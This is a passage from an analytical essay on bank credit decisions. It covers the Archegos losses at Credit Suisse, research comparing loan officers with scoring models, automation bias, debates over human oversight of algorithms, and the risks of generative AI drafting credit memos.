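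| December 2020 | $31 million | $345 million |
| January 2021 | $476 million | $1,460 million |

Staff had some reason to distrust the PFE. The bank had changed its method in January 2020, and several large figures came from faulty data or calculations. Staff usually responded to a high PFE by investigating the number or discounting it. Specialists confirmed in early February 2021 that the figures for Archegos were valid under the model. But by 5 March, three weeks before the default, the PFE had dropped to about $220,000, partly because Archegos had posted another $500 million of margin, and anyone who looked only at the PFE that day would have thought the problem was over.

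The stress tests gave a more consistent warning, but they also understated the danger because they were based on all shares in a market falling together. This made bets against a share index appear to protect the bank. If a client has $10 billion in a few shares and has bet $8 billion against an index, a 30% fall across the market loses it $3 billion on the shares but gains it $2.4 billion on the index, for a net loss of $0.6 billion. If only its own shares fall by 30%, it loses $3 billion. Archegos had concentrated positions of this kind, and the bank's credit analysts who covered it knew that it probably held the same shares through other banks.

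### Who could have acted

When Archegos exceeded its limits, staff repeatedly changed the test or the limits. From September 2020 they used a milder stress test, which assumed a 20% fall in developed markets instead of 30%, but Archegos was still at nearly twice the limit. In February 2021 they raised the PFE limit to $50 million and the stress-test limit to $500 million. At the same time they lowered Archegos's credit rating to a grade for which the bank's guidance allowed a PFE of only $10 million. The PFE was about $46 million when they wrote the proposal, so the higher limit would have ended the PFE breach without reducing the risk.

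The bank could also demand more margin at three days' notice. Credit risk staff wanted $1 billion in February. The head of the risk team inside the trading business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". He requested $750 million, and Archegos agreed to $500 million. He had received a calculation showing that the rules already in force for Archegos's other account would require $3 billion. The investigators found no evidence that he shared it with the credit risk staff.

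| Who | What they could have done | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Traders | Check the client's limits before trading | Left credit risk to the business's risk team |
| Head of that team, a former salesman who had covered Archegos | Demand margin under the contract | Negotiated for terms that Archegos might accept |
| Credit analyst and his supervisor | Warn their seniors and refuse to support exceptions | Warned them from September 2020, but also helped to justify higher limits |
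| Senior committee | Set a deadline or take the case to the top of the bank | In March 2021, asked for $250 million if talks on a new margin system stalled |
| The two heads of the business | Act on the weekly risk reports | Each said that the US swaps business was not his responsibility |

The committee could escalate a case to the investment bank's chief executive only when its members disagreed. They agreed about Archegos, so the case did not go to him. He and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing of Archegos on 24 March. Two days later Archegos was in default. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, some 340 times the roughly $16 million it had earned from the client in 2020.

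Archegos probably deceived the bank about its positions, and a US jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024. The investigators still concluded that staff had ample information to act on. That conclusion seems right, even though one of the two models failed badly. The size of the positions, the thin margin and the stress tests all indicated high risk, and people with the authority to reduce it chose not to.

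The board commissioned the investigation, however, and the finding that nobody had alerted the directors suited them. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, a commentary on Risk.net, objects that the investigators ignored a US rule requiring a swap dealer's board or chief executive to review quarterly risk reports. The bank's chief financial officer also ran the two UK companies that held the Archegos trades. If he reviewed those reports, he could have raised the breaches with a more senior risk committee.

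Credit Suisse took action against 23 people. It dismissed nine of them and imposed about $70 million in financial penalties, including cancelled bonuses and reclaimed pay. It also recognised some risk staff who had raised the alarm. In July 2023, after UBS had taken over Credit Suisse, the Federal Reserve imposed a penalty of $269 million and the PRA imposed one of £87 million, according to FX News Group's *UBS resolves Credit Suisse regulatory matters related to Archegos* (2023). The Federal Reserve has since lifted its measures, as Swissinfo's *Fed lifts measures against UBS and Credit Suisse for Archegos* reports.

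In *Archegos* (2023), the Swiss supervisor FINMA found serious and systematic breaches of financial market law and announced proceedings against one former manager. FINMA cannot impose fines, Swissinfo notes, but it ordered the bank to have a control function assess the risks taken by certain staff before it sets their bonuses. Earlier that year, in a case about the financier Lex Greensill, FINMA (2023) had ordered Credit Suisse to record the responsibilities of its roughly 600 most senior employees. Such a record would have made it harder for both heads of a business to say that someone else was responsible for part of it.

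### Elish's "moral crumple zone"

A name on a file can also protect the wrong people. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the nearest operator can absorb the blame, protecting the system and those who built it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

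One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. They made serious errors, but Elish objects to accounts that treat those errors separately from the automation that had left the pilots so little practice.

A credit officer could be in this position for at least three reasons:

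1. **She has no time.** The false turnover figure is visible only in the original accounts, which take 20 minutes to read, and she has five minutes per case.
2. **She has no information.** A closed model gives the hotel a PD of 3%, and the summary on her screen leaves out the cancelled contract.
3. **She has no power.** She declines the loan, and a sales manager has the refusal reversed, as he usually does.

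In each case, whoever set those conditions is mainly responsible for the bad loan, but the officer still answers for what she writes. If she certifies that she read the accounts when she didn't, she has made a false record, even if nobody could have read them in the time available.

The Archegos case also includes an example of this. Between 11 and 19 March 2021 the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion of collateral, and the analysts covering the account approved every payment. They could not lawfully refuse, because the contract entitled Archegos to withdraw the money. The bank did have a choice about whether to demand new margin at three days' notice, which the business regarded as a "nuclear" option. An investigator who read only the approvals would see that the analysts had approved $2.4 billion of payments shortly before the default.

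Elish's argument can become an excuse, since almost anyone in a bank can claim to have been too busy. What people wrote at the time helps distinguish valid claims from excuses. The credit analyst had complained in September 2020 that the business's risk team was "run by a salesperson learning the role". Senior committee members had the figures and the authority but left no record of a comparable objection.

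### Does a name change anything before the loss?

Supporters of senior-manager regimes reply that assigning blame after a loss is only part of the purpose. Someone who knows he will have to explain a decision has a reason to ask questions while there is still time. In a 2020 PRA evaluation, most firms said the UK regime had improved behaviour, but they were reporting on themselves to their own regulator.

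The two cases here only partly support the reply. At Credit Suisse, the gap between the two heads of the business shows what can happen when nobody is named as a risk's owner. But the committee did name the head of the business's risk team as the owner of its March decision, with a target date in April, and Archegos defaulted before then. At TSB, Abarca was the named owner of the risk that the move would disrupt services, but the disruption still happened.

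Naming someone seems most likely to help when that person can change the conditions that cause the loss. If the hotel's bank names only the officer, the senior manager has little reason to give her more than five minutes per case. He has a reason to hire more officers or send them fewer cases if his own statement of responsibilities covers their workload.

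## Do officers make better credit decisions than the model alone?

Officers do better than a model in some kinds of lending and worse in others. They have helped most with small firms that leave few records. They have done worst with complicated applications, or when their pay gave them a reason to approve bad loans. Few lending studies make the comparison a bank needs, between the model alone, an officer alone and an officer with the model.

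### A trial with three groups

Suppose a bank receives 3,000 applications for loans on the hotel's terms, so a repaid loan earns €4,000 and a default costs €80,000. It assigns them at random to three groups of 1,000. The model decides one group alone. In another, an officer decides without seeing the PD. In the last, she sees the PD and the model's recommendation first. Each review costs €150. The results might look like this:

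| Who decides | Loans made | Defaults | Default rate | Profit per application, after reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 800 | 24 | 3.0% | €1,184 |
| Officer alone | 500 | 11 | 2.2% | €926 |
| Officer with model | 780 | 20 | 2.6% | €1,290 |

The officer alone has the lowest default rate but the lowest profit, because she declined many companies that would have repaid. Profit per application is therefore a better measure than default rate. It also avoids the selective labels problem, because a declined application earns nothing whether or not the company would have repaid, so its profit is always known. Random assignment makes the three groups alike on average, so their profits can be compared directly.

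An ordinary override report would give a much worse picture of the same officer. Assume that the model, left alone with the last group, would again have made 800 loans with 24 defaults, and that the officer departed from it in 100 cases:

| Officer's override | Cases | Companies that would default | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, although the model recommended approval | 60 | 8 | +€432,000 |
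| Approved, although the model recommended declining | 40 | 4 | −€176,000 |

The officer added €256,000 in total, or €106 per application after the cost of her reviews, because her 60 refusals saved far more than her 40 approvals lost. Of her overrides, the bank has repayment data only for the approvals. One in ten of these defaulted, compared with 2.2% of the loans on which she and the model agreed, so her overrides look like a mistake if judged on repayment data alone.

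The bank could find out which overrides help by deciding some of the disagreements at random. Approving half of her 60 refusals this way would lose the bank about €216,000, so it would be wise to run the test on smaller loans.

Luck is harder to deal with, because one extra default changes the result by €84,000. With 1,000 applications in each group, the €106 difference has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about €550. The bank would need about 210,000 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference that small at the usual 5% significance level.

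### People against software in car lending

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared loans from a car lender that randomly assigned applications to software or to its human underwriters. The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. For example, if 10% of the underwriters' loans had defaulted, about 9.3% of the software's would have. The 2020 working paper by Jansen and colleagues reports a sample of 140,000 applications and higher interest rates on the software's loans, so better selection probably explains only part of the extra profit.

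Underwriters and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results got considerably worse, while the software's stayed fairly stable. This raises doubts about banks' practice of automating easy cases and sending hard ones to officers.

But loans can be hard to judge for different reasons. A car loan may be hard because many figures in the application affect one another, and software is good at combining figures. The hotel loan is hard because the hotel's largest client has cancelled a contract, which no figure in the application reflects. Car lenders often receive applications through dealers, so an underwriter may never speak to the borrower and has little chance to learn such a fact.

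Indarte (2021), who discussed the study at a conference, separates two possible explanations for the model's advantage: better incentives and better processing of information. The experiment offers some support for both, because underwriters struggled with complexity and fell further behind the model at approval thresholds where their interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's.

The experiment compared software with underwriters at a single lender. It does not show how well the underwriters would have done if they had seen the software's recommendation. The results also cover only loans that were made, so a fuller comparison would count the good borrowers that the software and the underwriters each turned away.

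Lenders don't agree either. Khoei finds that US car lenders vary widely in how much of their underwriting they automate, with some still leaving it mainly to people.

### Soft information

An officer's main advantage over a model is soft information, which only the person who collected it can easily verify. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) gives the example of a loan officer who estimates a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunch and multiplying by the average price of a meal.

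Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested whether such knowledge improves on a machine learning model. They worked with Credit2B, a company that scores business customers for suppliers who sell to them on credit. Its neural network, introduced in 2017, recommends a credit line for each customer. The study covered 428 suppliers with close to 500,000 customers between them. In late 2018 the researchers gave a random half of the suppliers an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended line.

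Suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommendations, and their late payments fell by 13% more than those of the other suppliers. The improvement came mainly from customers that were private firms without social media accounts. The extra discretion made no detectable difference to payment by listed companies or by private firms that used social media, apparently because the model's data already covered most of what the suppliers knew about them.

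Suppliers made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, so much of what they knew was good news about customers the model had underrated. An officer who looks only for hidden dangers would miss it.

Among customers whom several suppliers were competing to serve, however, suppliers with the slider had *worse* payment results than the others. But orders across their whole business rose by 68% more, and a supplier may sensibly accept more risk to win a sale. If it sells goods for €10,000 that cost it €8,000, it gains €2,000 when the customer pays and loses €8,000 when the customer does not. The sale is worth making up to a PD of 20%, compared with 4.76% for the hotel loan. *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), the published version, summarises the effects as more pronounced in competitive markets, so it would be unwise to rely on the working paper's finding about late payments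 in those markets.

The experiment has other limits:

- It compared more discretion with less. Even before the slider, the average loan differed from the recommended line by 62%, so the control group was not the model alone.
- It followed payments for only two months, and most of the "defaults" were short delays.
- The researchers did not register their customer groups in advance, which makes a chance finding in one of them more likely.
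- Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board, as the paper discloses.

Later evidence from China supports the same conclusion. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company that lends to small businesses. According to slides for the study, *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), officers at this Zhejiang lender decided alone from 2016 to 2020, an AI model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and officers have since decided with the model's recommendation. In this last arrangement, officers added more profit beyond the model when they used more soft information, and less when their interests conflicted with the company's.

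Officers wrote comments on the loans, so the researchers could see what kind of information the officers used. *AI-assisted Lending* (2026), a discussion of the study, lists business prospects, family support, referrals, and explanations of lawsuits or cash flow. But the lender did not assign applications at random, and a simple comparison of the three periods would mix the officers' effect with the effects of the pandemic and the economy.

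Soft information can also make decisions worse. *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) found that at a large US credit union, loans based on soft information turned out worse when officers were busy. An officer with five minutes for the hotel's file may give too much weight to a friendly phone call.

### A score that got committees to decide

Paravisini and Schoar found that a score can encourage bank staff to act on their private knowledge. Their experiment began in late 2010 at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small loans to small businesses. In eight branches, a committee of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists discussed each application. If the members could not decide, they sent it to a regional manager or asked the officer for more information, and both options were expensive.

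For four months, a research assistant sat in on the meetings and assigned each application at random to one of three procedures:

| | No score | Score shown at the start | Score shown after a provisional decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 335 | 563 | 523 |
| Committee reached a decision | 89.0% | 93.1% | 95.0% |
| Average time | 4.7 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Issued loans in default after 12 months | 9.5% | 8.8% | 8.9% |

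Paravisini and Schoar estimate that scores reduced the share of undecided cases by 4.6 percentage points, or about 42%, after allowing for differences between applications. Committees also spent longer on each application, especially those that were already difficult.

When the score came after a provisional decision, about three quarters of the gain appeared before anyone had seen the score, when the committee knew only that it was coming. The score contained no new facts, because the bank calculated it from information already in the file. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the prospect of a score gave members a stronger incentive to use what they knew. Members may have worked harder because a colleague could soon check their judgement, or they may have felt safer making a decision that the score would support.

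The gap between applications with and without scores disappeared by the third month. Committees seemed to have learned to guess the scores, so the average results probably understate the effect.

The evidence on loan quality is weaker. The differences between the default rates in the table are too small to distinguish from chance. When Paravisini and Schoar compared the eight branches with eight similar ones, defaults were 1.2 percentage points lower where committees had scores, but this was significant only at the 10% level. The trial is evidence that a score helps a committee, but it doesn't show whether a committee improves on the score, because it had no group of applications decided by the score alone. Committees also rejected almost no applicants (0.3% of the decisions made without a score) because officers had already screened them in the field. The committees mostly used their judgement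 to decide how much to lend.

### A second approver with different incentives

A colleague's review may have a similar effect to a score. *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) used 75,000 mortgage applications to study what happens when a risk manager must also approve a loan. The bank required this second approval when an application's recorded data put it above a certain level of risk.

Berg compared loans on either side of that threshold. Borrowers just above and just below it are nearly identical, so a sudden difference in their default rates is probably due to the risk manager. The bank also moved the threshold, which let Berg compare similar loans before and after the change. He found that the risk manager's involvement cut default rates by more than half.

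According to Berg's 2014 working paper, the applications date from 2008 to 2011, and the bank rewarded loan officers for volume but held risk managers responsible for risk. In slides on the study, Berg compares the risk manager to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against making someone a saint. The devil's advocate knew no more than anyone else and rarely had to block a candidate, because his presence alone made others behave properly. A loan officer who expects questions may likewise drop a weak application before anyone else sees it.

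DeYoung (2014), who discussed an early version at a conference, called the result large and very robust but wanted to know more about its causes. Loan officers may have altered some ratings to keep weak loans in the group that needed no second approval, which would have made that group look worse. The study also compares approval by one person with approval by two, and neither with the model alone, so it cannot show that the bank would have lost money by letting software decide.

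Giving one person clear authority can improve judgement too. In 2002 and 2003, many Chinese banks moved lending authority to individual loan officers. Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015) found in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* that the banks' internal ratings then predicted loan outcomes better. The improvement was greater when the officer and the branch president who approved the loan had worked together longer. Because this was a reform, not an experiment, other changes in Chinese banking may have contributed. Still, the result suggests that officers collect better information when the decision is theirs.

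### Officers who change the inputs

Letting the model decide may not solve the problem of officers' incentives, because officers often enter the data the model uses. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, examined almost 250,000 retail loan applications at a bank whose ratings used only hard information, such as income, that others can in principle verify. The bank paid its loan officers by volume, and they manipulated the ratings significantly.

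An earlier version by Berg and colleagues describes how officers changed the inputs and reran the rating when an application fell short of the cut-off, sometimes several times, until it passed. They made more of these attempts near the cut-off, and when the bank moved the cut-off, the attempts moved with it. Loans with more attempts defaulted more often, so officers were not simply correcting typing errors.

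The nurse with a PD of 7% uses 90% of her credit card limits. An officer who needs one more loan for his bonus could enter 50% instead. The model would then give a PD of 4.8%, which is below the bank's 5% cut-off, and recommend approval, although her true PD would still be 7%. The officer would in effect have overridden the model, but no override report would include the case.

*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* puts the cost of manipulation at 1.5 percentage points of the bank's return on equity, and finds that officers with poor sales manipulated more towards the end of the year. It concludes that banks must either remove the skewed incentives or reliably detect false inputs. A bank can keep a record of every attempt, not just the last, compare a random sample of inputs with the original documents, and have somebody without a sales target enter the data.

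Manipulation can also bias a comparison between officers and a model. If officers enter the data for the "model alone" group in a trial, that group's results depend on the officers' honesty as well as on the model. A bank might then blame the model for defaults that its own staff caused by entering false data.

### Old customers and the Covid shock

Banks that know a firm well often protect it in a downturn, when a newer lender might cut its credit or charge more. In *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending*, a discussion of research on Italian banks, Ruzzier (2025) calls this the insurance role of bank relationships. Whether AI scoring weakens this role is relevant to the claim that officers are most useful in a shock.

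*Artificial intelligence and relationship lending* (Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi, 2025) combines data on Italian banks' investments in AI credit scoring with loan records from the year before and the year after the start of the pandemic. It finds that AI reduced relationship lending's usual tendency to move against the economic cycle, which affected firms' credit, investment and employment. It also finds that AI gave firms no additional credit or protection from higher interest rates during the Covid crisis.

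The study measures the supply and effects of credit, not whether the lending decisions were sound, so it does not show whether a bank should hand its decisions back to officers in a crisis. A loan to an old customer in 2020 might have saved a healthy hotel or merely delayed the failure of a weak one. The banks also chose whether to invest in AI, so those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

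### Would stronger models change the results?

All of these lending studies except the Chinese one use models that are at least six years old, so a bank has to ask which findings would still hold with a better model. That depends on why people and models differed.

In car lending, the underwriters did worse than software already in use by 2020. A newer model should combine the same figures at least as well, so people working alone have probably not caught up.

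Models miss soft information more because of missing data than weak algorithms. A better neural network could not make up for records that do not exist, as with the thin credit files that Blattner and Nelson studied. Evidence from Zhejiang, where officers have worked with an AI model since 2023, also suggests that officers' knowledge still has some value. A language model that reads emails, contracts and the officer's own notes could capture part of that knowledge. It still could not use facts that nobody had written down, so someone would have to visit a restaurant at lunchtime, for example, and record what they saw.

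The findings about incentives should remain valid longest. Even a good model can give the wrong PD when an officer enters a false income, although a better one might detect that the income does not fit the applicant's job. In Colombia, most of the benefit came from committees knowing that a score would follow, and the score does not seem to need to be very accurate to have that effect. But committees there could learn to predict a simple score within about two months. A complex machine learning model's score would be much harder to predict, and committees might trust it less or defer to it more.

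Beyond lending, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were most likely to succeed on tasks where people already outperformed the AI.

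This suggests that when a lender's model is more accurate than the officer, involving the officer will often make decisions worse, and that when the officer is more accurate, seeing the model's estimate will often help. As models improve, more loans will fall into the first situation. However, the experiments cover many tasks besides lending, and the search covered only studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. Their average result is also of little use for judging cases in which the officer knows something the model does not. How officers use the model matters too. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate decisions after being encouraged to question an AI's recommendations.

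### For which loans does judgement help?

The evidence differs so much between kinds of loan that a single policy for all of them would be hard to defend:

| Loans | What the evidence suggests | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier credit to private firms without social media | Extra discretion reduced late payments | Only two months of results |
| Supplier credit to listed firms, or private firms on social media | Extra discretion did not improve payment | The model never decided entirely alone |
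| Small-business loans in Zhejiang | Officers added more profit when they used more soft information | No random assignment |
| Small-business loans in Colombia | Scores helped committees reach decisions | No test of the score alone |
| Simple, low-risk car loans | People and software did about equally well | No test of underwriters with the software's advice |
| Risky or complex car loans | Software did better than people | The same |
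| Mortgages above a risk threshold | A risk manager's approval cut defaults | No comparison with a model alone |

For simple car loans, equal performance favors software because human review costs money. For mortgages, the evidence supports having a second approver with no sales target, but it doesn't show that every mortgage needs an officer.

No randomised three-way trial appears to cover company loans of the hotel's size, applications outside a model's validity range, or language models that read a borrower's accounts and draft the officer's recommendation. Banks that reserve decisions on such loans and applications for officers are relying on reasoning and on evidence from other kinds of lending.

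Such a trial would be difficult for one bank to run. In the referral example, the better officer gained the bank €662 on a case with a PD of 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, the bank would need about 5,500 applications with an officer and another 5,500 without. At 500 applications a year, the trial would take 22 years, and the bank would replace both the model and most of the officers before it ended. Several banks could pool their applications and finish sooner, provided their officers had similar information, time and pay.

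## Why does sign-off become a formality, and what prevents it?

Sign-off is a formality when the officer would have signed whatever the file contained. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without enough checking. Other causes are her workload, the rules about when she must give reasons, and the order in which she sees the information.

### The price of disagreeing

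Suppose the officer's day is full, with 12 cases at 40 minutes each. She can agree with the model in one click, but to disagree she has to choose a reason code, write an explanation and persuade a second approver, which takes another 25 minutes. Two overrides add 50 minutes, more than the time for a whole case, so she must either leave a case undecided or read the other files faster.

She also risks more blame for overriding the model than for following it. If she approves the hotel's loan and the hotel defaults, the record will show either that she followed the model's recommendation or that she went against it on her own judgement alone.

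Reviewers also rarely find errors. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, even a perfect reviewer finds nothing wrong in 98 of every 100 files. After some months, she may reasonably conclude that her checks are a waste of time. A more accurate model makes that conclusion more likely, although each remaining error may be just as expensive.

Most screens show the recommendation before the borrower's accounts. An officer who has already seen a 3% estimate for the probability of default can easily read the accounts for signs that 3% is right.

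### Guessing before seeing the score

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested whether that order matters. They recruited 732 members of the public online and asked each to estimate the default risk of 40 borrowers, drawn from 300 LendingClub loans. A machine learning model estimated the risk of the same loans from the same seven facts that participants saw.

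Each estimate earned a score of 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. An estimate of 20% scored 0.96 if the borrower repaid and 0.36 if the borrower defaulted. Participants earned more money for higher scores.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| The borrower's details only | 0.757 |
| The details and the model's estimate | 0.802 |
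| The details first, then the model's estimate after a first guess | 0.813 |
| The details and the model's estimate, then the loan's true outcome | 0.779 |
| For comparison, the model alone | 0.823 |

Having people guess before they saw the model's estimate gave the best results of any arrangement that involved a person. The gain over just showing them the estimate was small, about what a 1.35% improvement in the model's own score would have achieved. Participants seemed to learn from the model, since even their first guesses averaged 0.799, compared with 0.757 for people who never saw its estimates.

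Two other designs, filling in the model's estimate as the default answer and listing the facts that had raised or lowered it, made no significant difference to accuracy. Telling people how each loan had turned out made their estimates less accurate. After the first result, many moved their estimates towards 0% or 100%, as if they should have foreseen the outcome. A bank that tells its officers about every default without context might lead them to make the same mistake.

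In every arrangement, people's predictions were worse than the model's. Groups that more often copied its estimate tended to score higher, so the benefit of guessing first doesn't show that people became good at catching the model's errors. Higher confidence did not mean higher accuracy, and in two of the arrangements the more confident participants did worse. Only participants who saw the list of facts relied on the model more when its estimate was better.

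The participants were not loan officers, and they had no facts that the model lacked. An officer who can phone the hotel has more to contribute. But the experiment casts doubt on whether a person will spot a bad estimate just by reviewing the same data.

### A score can change how much risk people accept

In a later experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) separated the estimate of risk from the decision to accept it. They recruited 1,100 members of the public for a task about government home-improvement loans. The instructions said the loans were meant both to help people on low incomes and to be repaid. A quarter of the participants estimated default risks, and the rest approved or rejected applicants. Within each group, some participants saw a model's risk estimate, without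 a recommendation, and others did not.

Those who saw the model's estimate put the applicants' average risk of default at 24.3%, compared with 38.5% without the model. But they rejected 23.1% of applicants, compared with 22.1% without the model, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Green and Chen conclude that the model made people less willing to accept a given risk. When people perceived an applicant's risk as 30%, the chance of rejection was 8.7% without the model's estimate and 18.8% with it. In a simulation where the model changed only people's risk estimates, and not their willingness to accept risk, rejections would have fallen to 14.9%, compared with 23.2% with both effects. The difference of 8.3 percentage points therefore comes from the simulation rather than an observed rise.

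Only the people who estimated risks were paid for accuracy, so another possible reading is that the people who made decisions gave the model less attention and continued to think the applicants risky. Green and Chen had to infer the deciders' view of each applicant from the other group's estimates, because asking them directly would have drawn their attention to risk.

If the finding holds for officers, a bank can accidentally change its risk appetite by showing them a PD. An officer would turn down hotels she would have accepted before, even though the board's policy and her authority had stayed the same. Participants did not seem to notice the change, so asking officers whether the PD influences them would not reveal it. A bank could check for it by comparing officers' decisions on the same old files with and without the PD.

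### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment with about 1,400 professionals in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some had a generic AI that discriminated, and others had one that its developers had programmed to be fair.

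Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, but participants' own biases still affected those decisions. In interviews afterwards, participants put their companies' interests ahead of fairness. The researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override the AI.

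Professional experience was therefore not enough. This is less surprising given that discrimination is hard to see in a single file. An officer reviewing a recommendation to refuse a woman cannot tell whether the model would have recommended approving a man with the same income and debts. To find out, somebody has to compare many decisions or run the same application twice with only the sex changed. The experiment did not measure how well bankers catch an error visible in one file, such as a false turnover figure.

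### Green's critique and the reply to it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to correct an algorithm's mistakes. The evidence, he argues, suggests that people cannot do this reliably. He argues that the policies also do harm, because promising human oversight makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person overseeing the algorithm, who may also take the blame when the algorithm fails.

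The same could happen in a bank. Suppose the model understates the probability that hotels will default, and a director asks what protects the bank. If everyone accepts the answer that an officer signs each loan, nobody corrects the model.

Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. He does not conclude that people should leave the decisions to algorithms.

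The best reply, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), accepts most of his evidence. It agrees that oversight fails easily, can add errors and bias, and can create an illusion of control when people have responsibility but no power to prevent harm, but it treats these as design faults. In its framework, a person oversees a system only if someone has assigned her the task and she is able to intervene, and oversight succeeds if harm becomes rarer or less severe.

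They also say that taking over when a system breaks down is easier than catching its errors, which in turn is easier than working with it to get better results than either the person or the system could alone. An officer might be unable to find a subtle error in a PD but able to run the lending desk when the data feed fails. Not all oversight has to happen case by case. An analyst who compares predicted and actual defaults on 2,000 hotel loans can find the understated PD that every officer missed.

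The reply works for a bank that measures what its officers catch, but not for one that has only their signatures, which is the situation Green describes. Both sides want evidence that a particular arrangement works, so they disagree less than they first seem to. Green's public review does not transfer well to a private lender, but a supervisor could ask to see the test results.

### Uncertain cases and unequal treatment

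Banks often send officers the cases in which the model is least certain. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that this can add discrimination in two ways. Groups with thin credit files get more uncertain predictions, so they depend more often on an officer's judgement, and that judgement may be biased.

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and all of them would repay. The model is uncertain about 100 applicants in group A and 300 in group B, and it approves the rest.

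| Officers' treatment of uncertain cases | Good payers declined in A | Good payers declined in B |
|---|---|---|
| Decline 10% in both groups | 10 | 30 |
| Decline 10% in A and 20% in B | 10 | 60 |

Even-handed officers still turn away three times as many good payers from group B, because they see three times as many. Bias among officers doubles that number. A bank that compared only the officers' decline rates would find nothing wrong in the first row.

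*Unequal Uncertainty* compares two ways of handling such cases under UK law. "Selective abstention" hides an uncertain prediction from the officer, who decides without it, while "selective friction" shows her the prediction with a yellow warning flag. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the lender cannot show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The article argues that abstention is harder to defend because it puts some groups through a different and less consistent process and discards information.

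The flag can also lead an officer to refuse an applicant the model leans towards approving, which is the case *Unequal Uncertainty* describes as most worrying. The officer may have information the model lacks, or she may be acting on prejudice or a dislike of uncertainty. The article reports that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour groups that are already advantaged. But the study it cites for this, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, is about American bail judges, so the same proportion may not hold for loan officers.

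The measure of uncertainty also matters. The article uses entropy, which is highest when the predicted probability is 50%. Since most borrowers have a PD far below that, entropy mainly picks out riskier applicants. It is 0.19 for a PD of 3% and 0.37 for a PD of 7%. A flag based on entropy would miss the shipping company with a PD of 1%, just as a referral band would.

If the bank knows that a PD is too low, it should hide or correct it, as in a suspension. A PD that is merely imprecise still contains information, so the officer can record her own view before seeing it, which gives the bank both her view and the PD.

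### When one system writes the whole file

In the examples so far, the officer has had the borrower's documents in front of her, but with generative AI she may not. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) describes how this might happen without anyone deciding on it. A bank buys a tool for "spreading", or copying figures from a borrower's accounts into the bank's standard format. The tool begins to warn when a borrower is close to breaching its loan conditions, and then to draft parts of the credit memo, which sets out the case for a loan. Staff come to rely on it, and risk ratings start to move with its output, although nobody has updated the credit policy or tested the tool for its new role.

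Suppose the hotel has debts of €600,000 and the tool reports an annual profit of €200,000. Debt is three times profit, and the logistic regression from the earlier example gives a PD of 2.9%. But the profit includes €60,000 from the one-off sale of a car park. Without that sale, profit is €140,000, debt is 4.3 times profit, and the PD is 5.4%. At that PD, the lender's expected profit on the hotel loan becomes an expected loss of about €560.

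The officer sees a profit of €200,000 in the spreadsheet, a memo that praises the hotel's earnings, and a recommendation to approve at a PD of 2.9%. All three agree because they come from the same reading of the accounts, so she could not find the error by comparing them, however carefully she did it.

A second, independent reading would help. If the tool misreads profit in 2% of files and a separate check misses one error in ten, the mistake remains in only 0.2% of files. More mistakes would remain if both readings tended to go wrong on the same files, as they might if the same language model, or two similar ones, did both.

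No officer can recheck every number. She should trace those for which a plausible error would change the decision, the terms or who has authority to approve the loan:

| Fact | Original source | Error that the memo could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Profit, turnover and debt | Signed accounts, including the notes | A one-off sale counted as normal profit |
| Cash | Statements straight from the borrower's bank | Money borrowed just before the year's end |
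| Other loans | Credit register, letters from lenders | A debt in a subsidiary's name |
| Main customers | Contracts and a phone call | A contract the client has cancelled |
| Collateral | Land register, independent valuation | Another lender's earlier mortgage |
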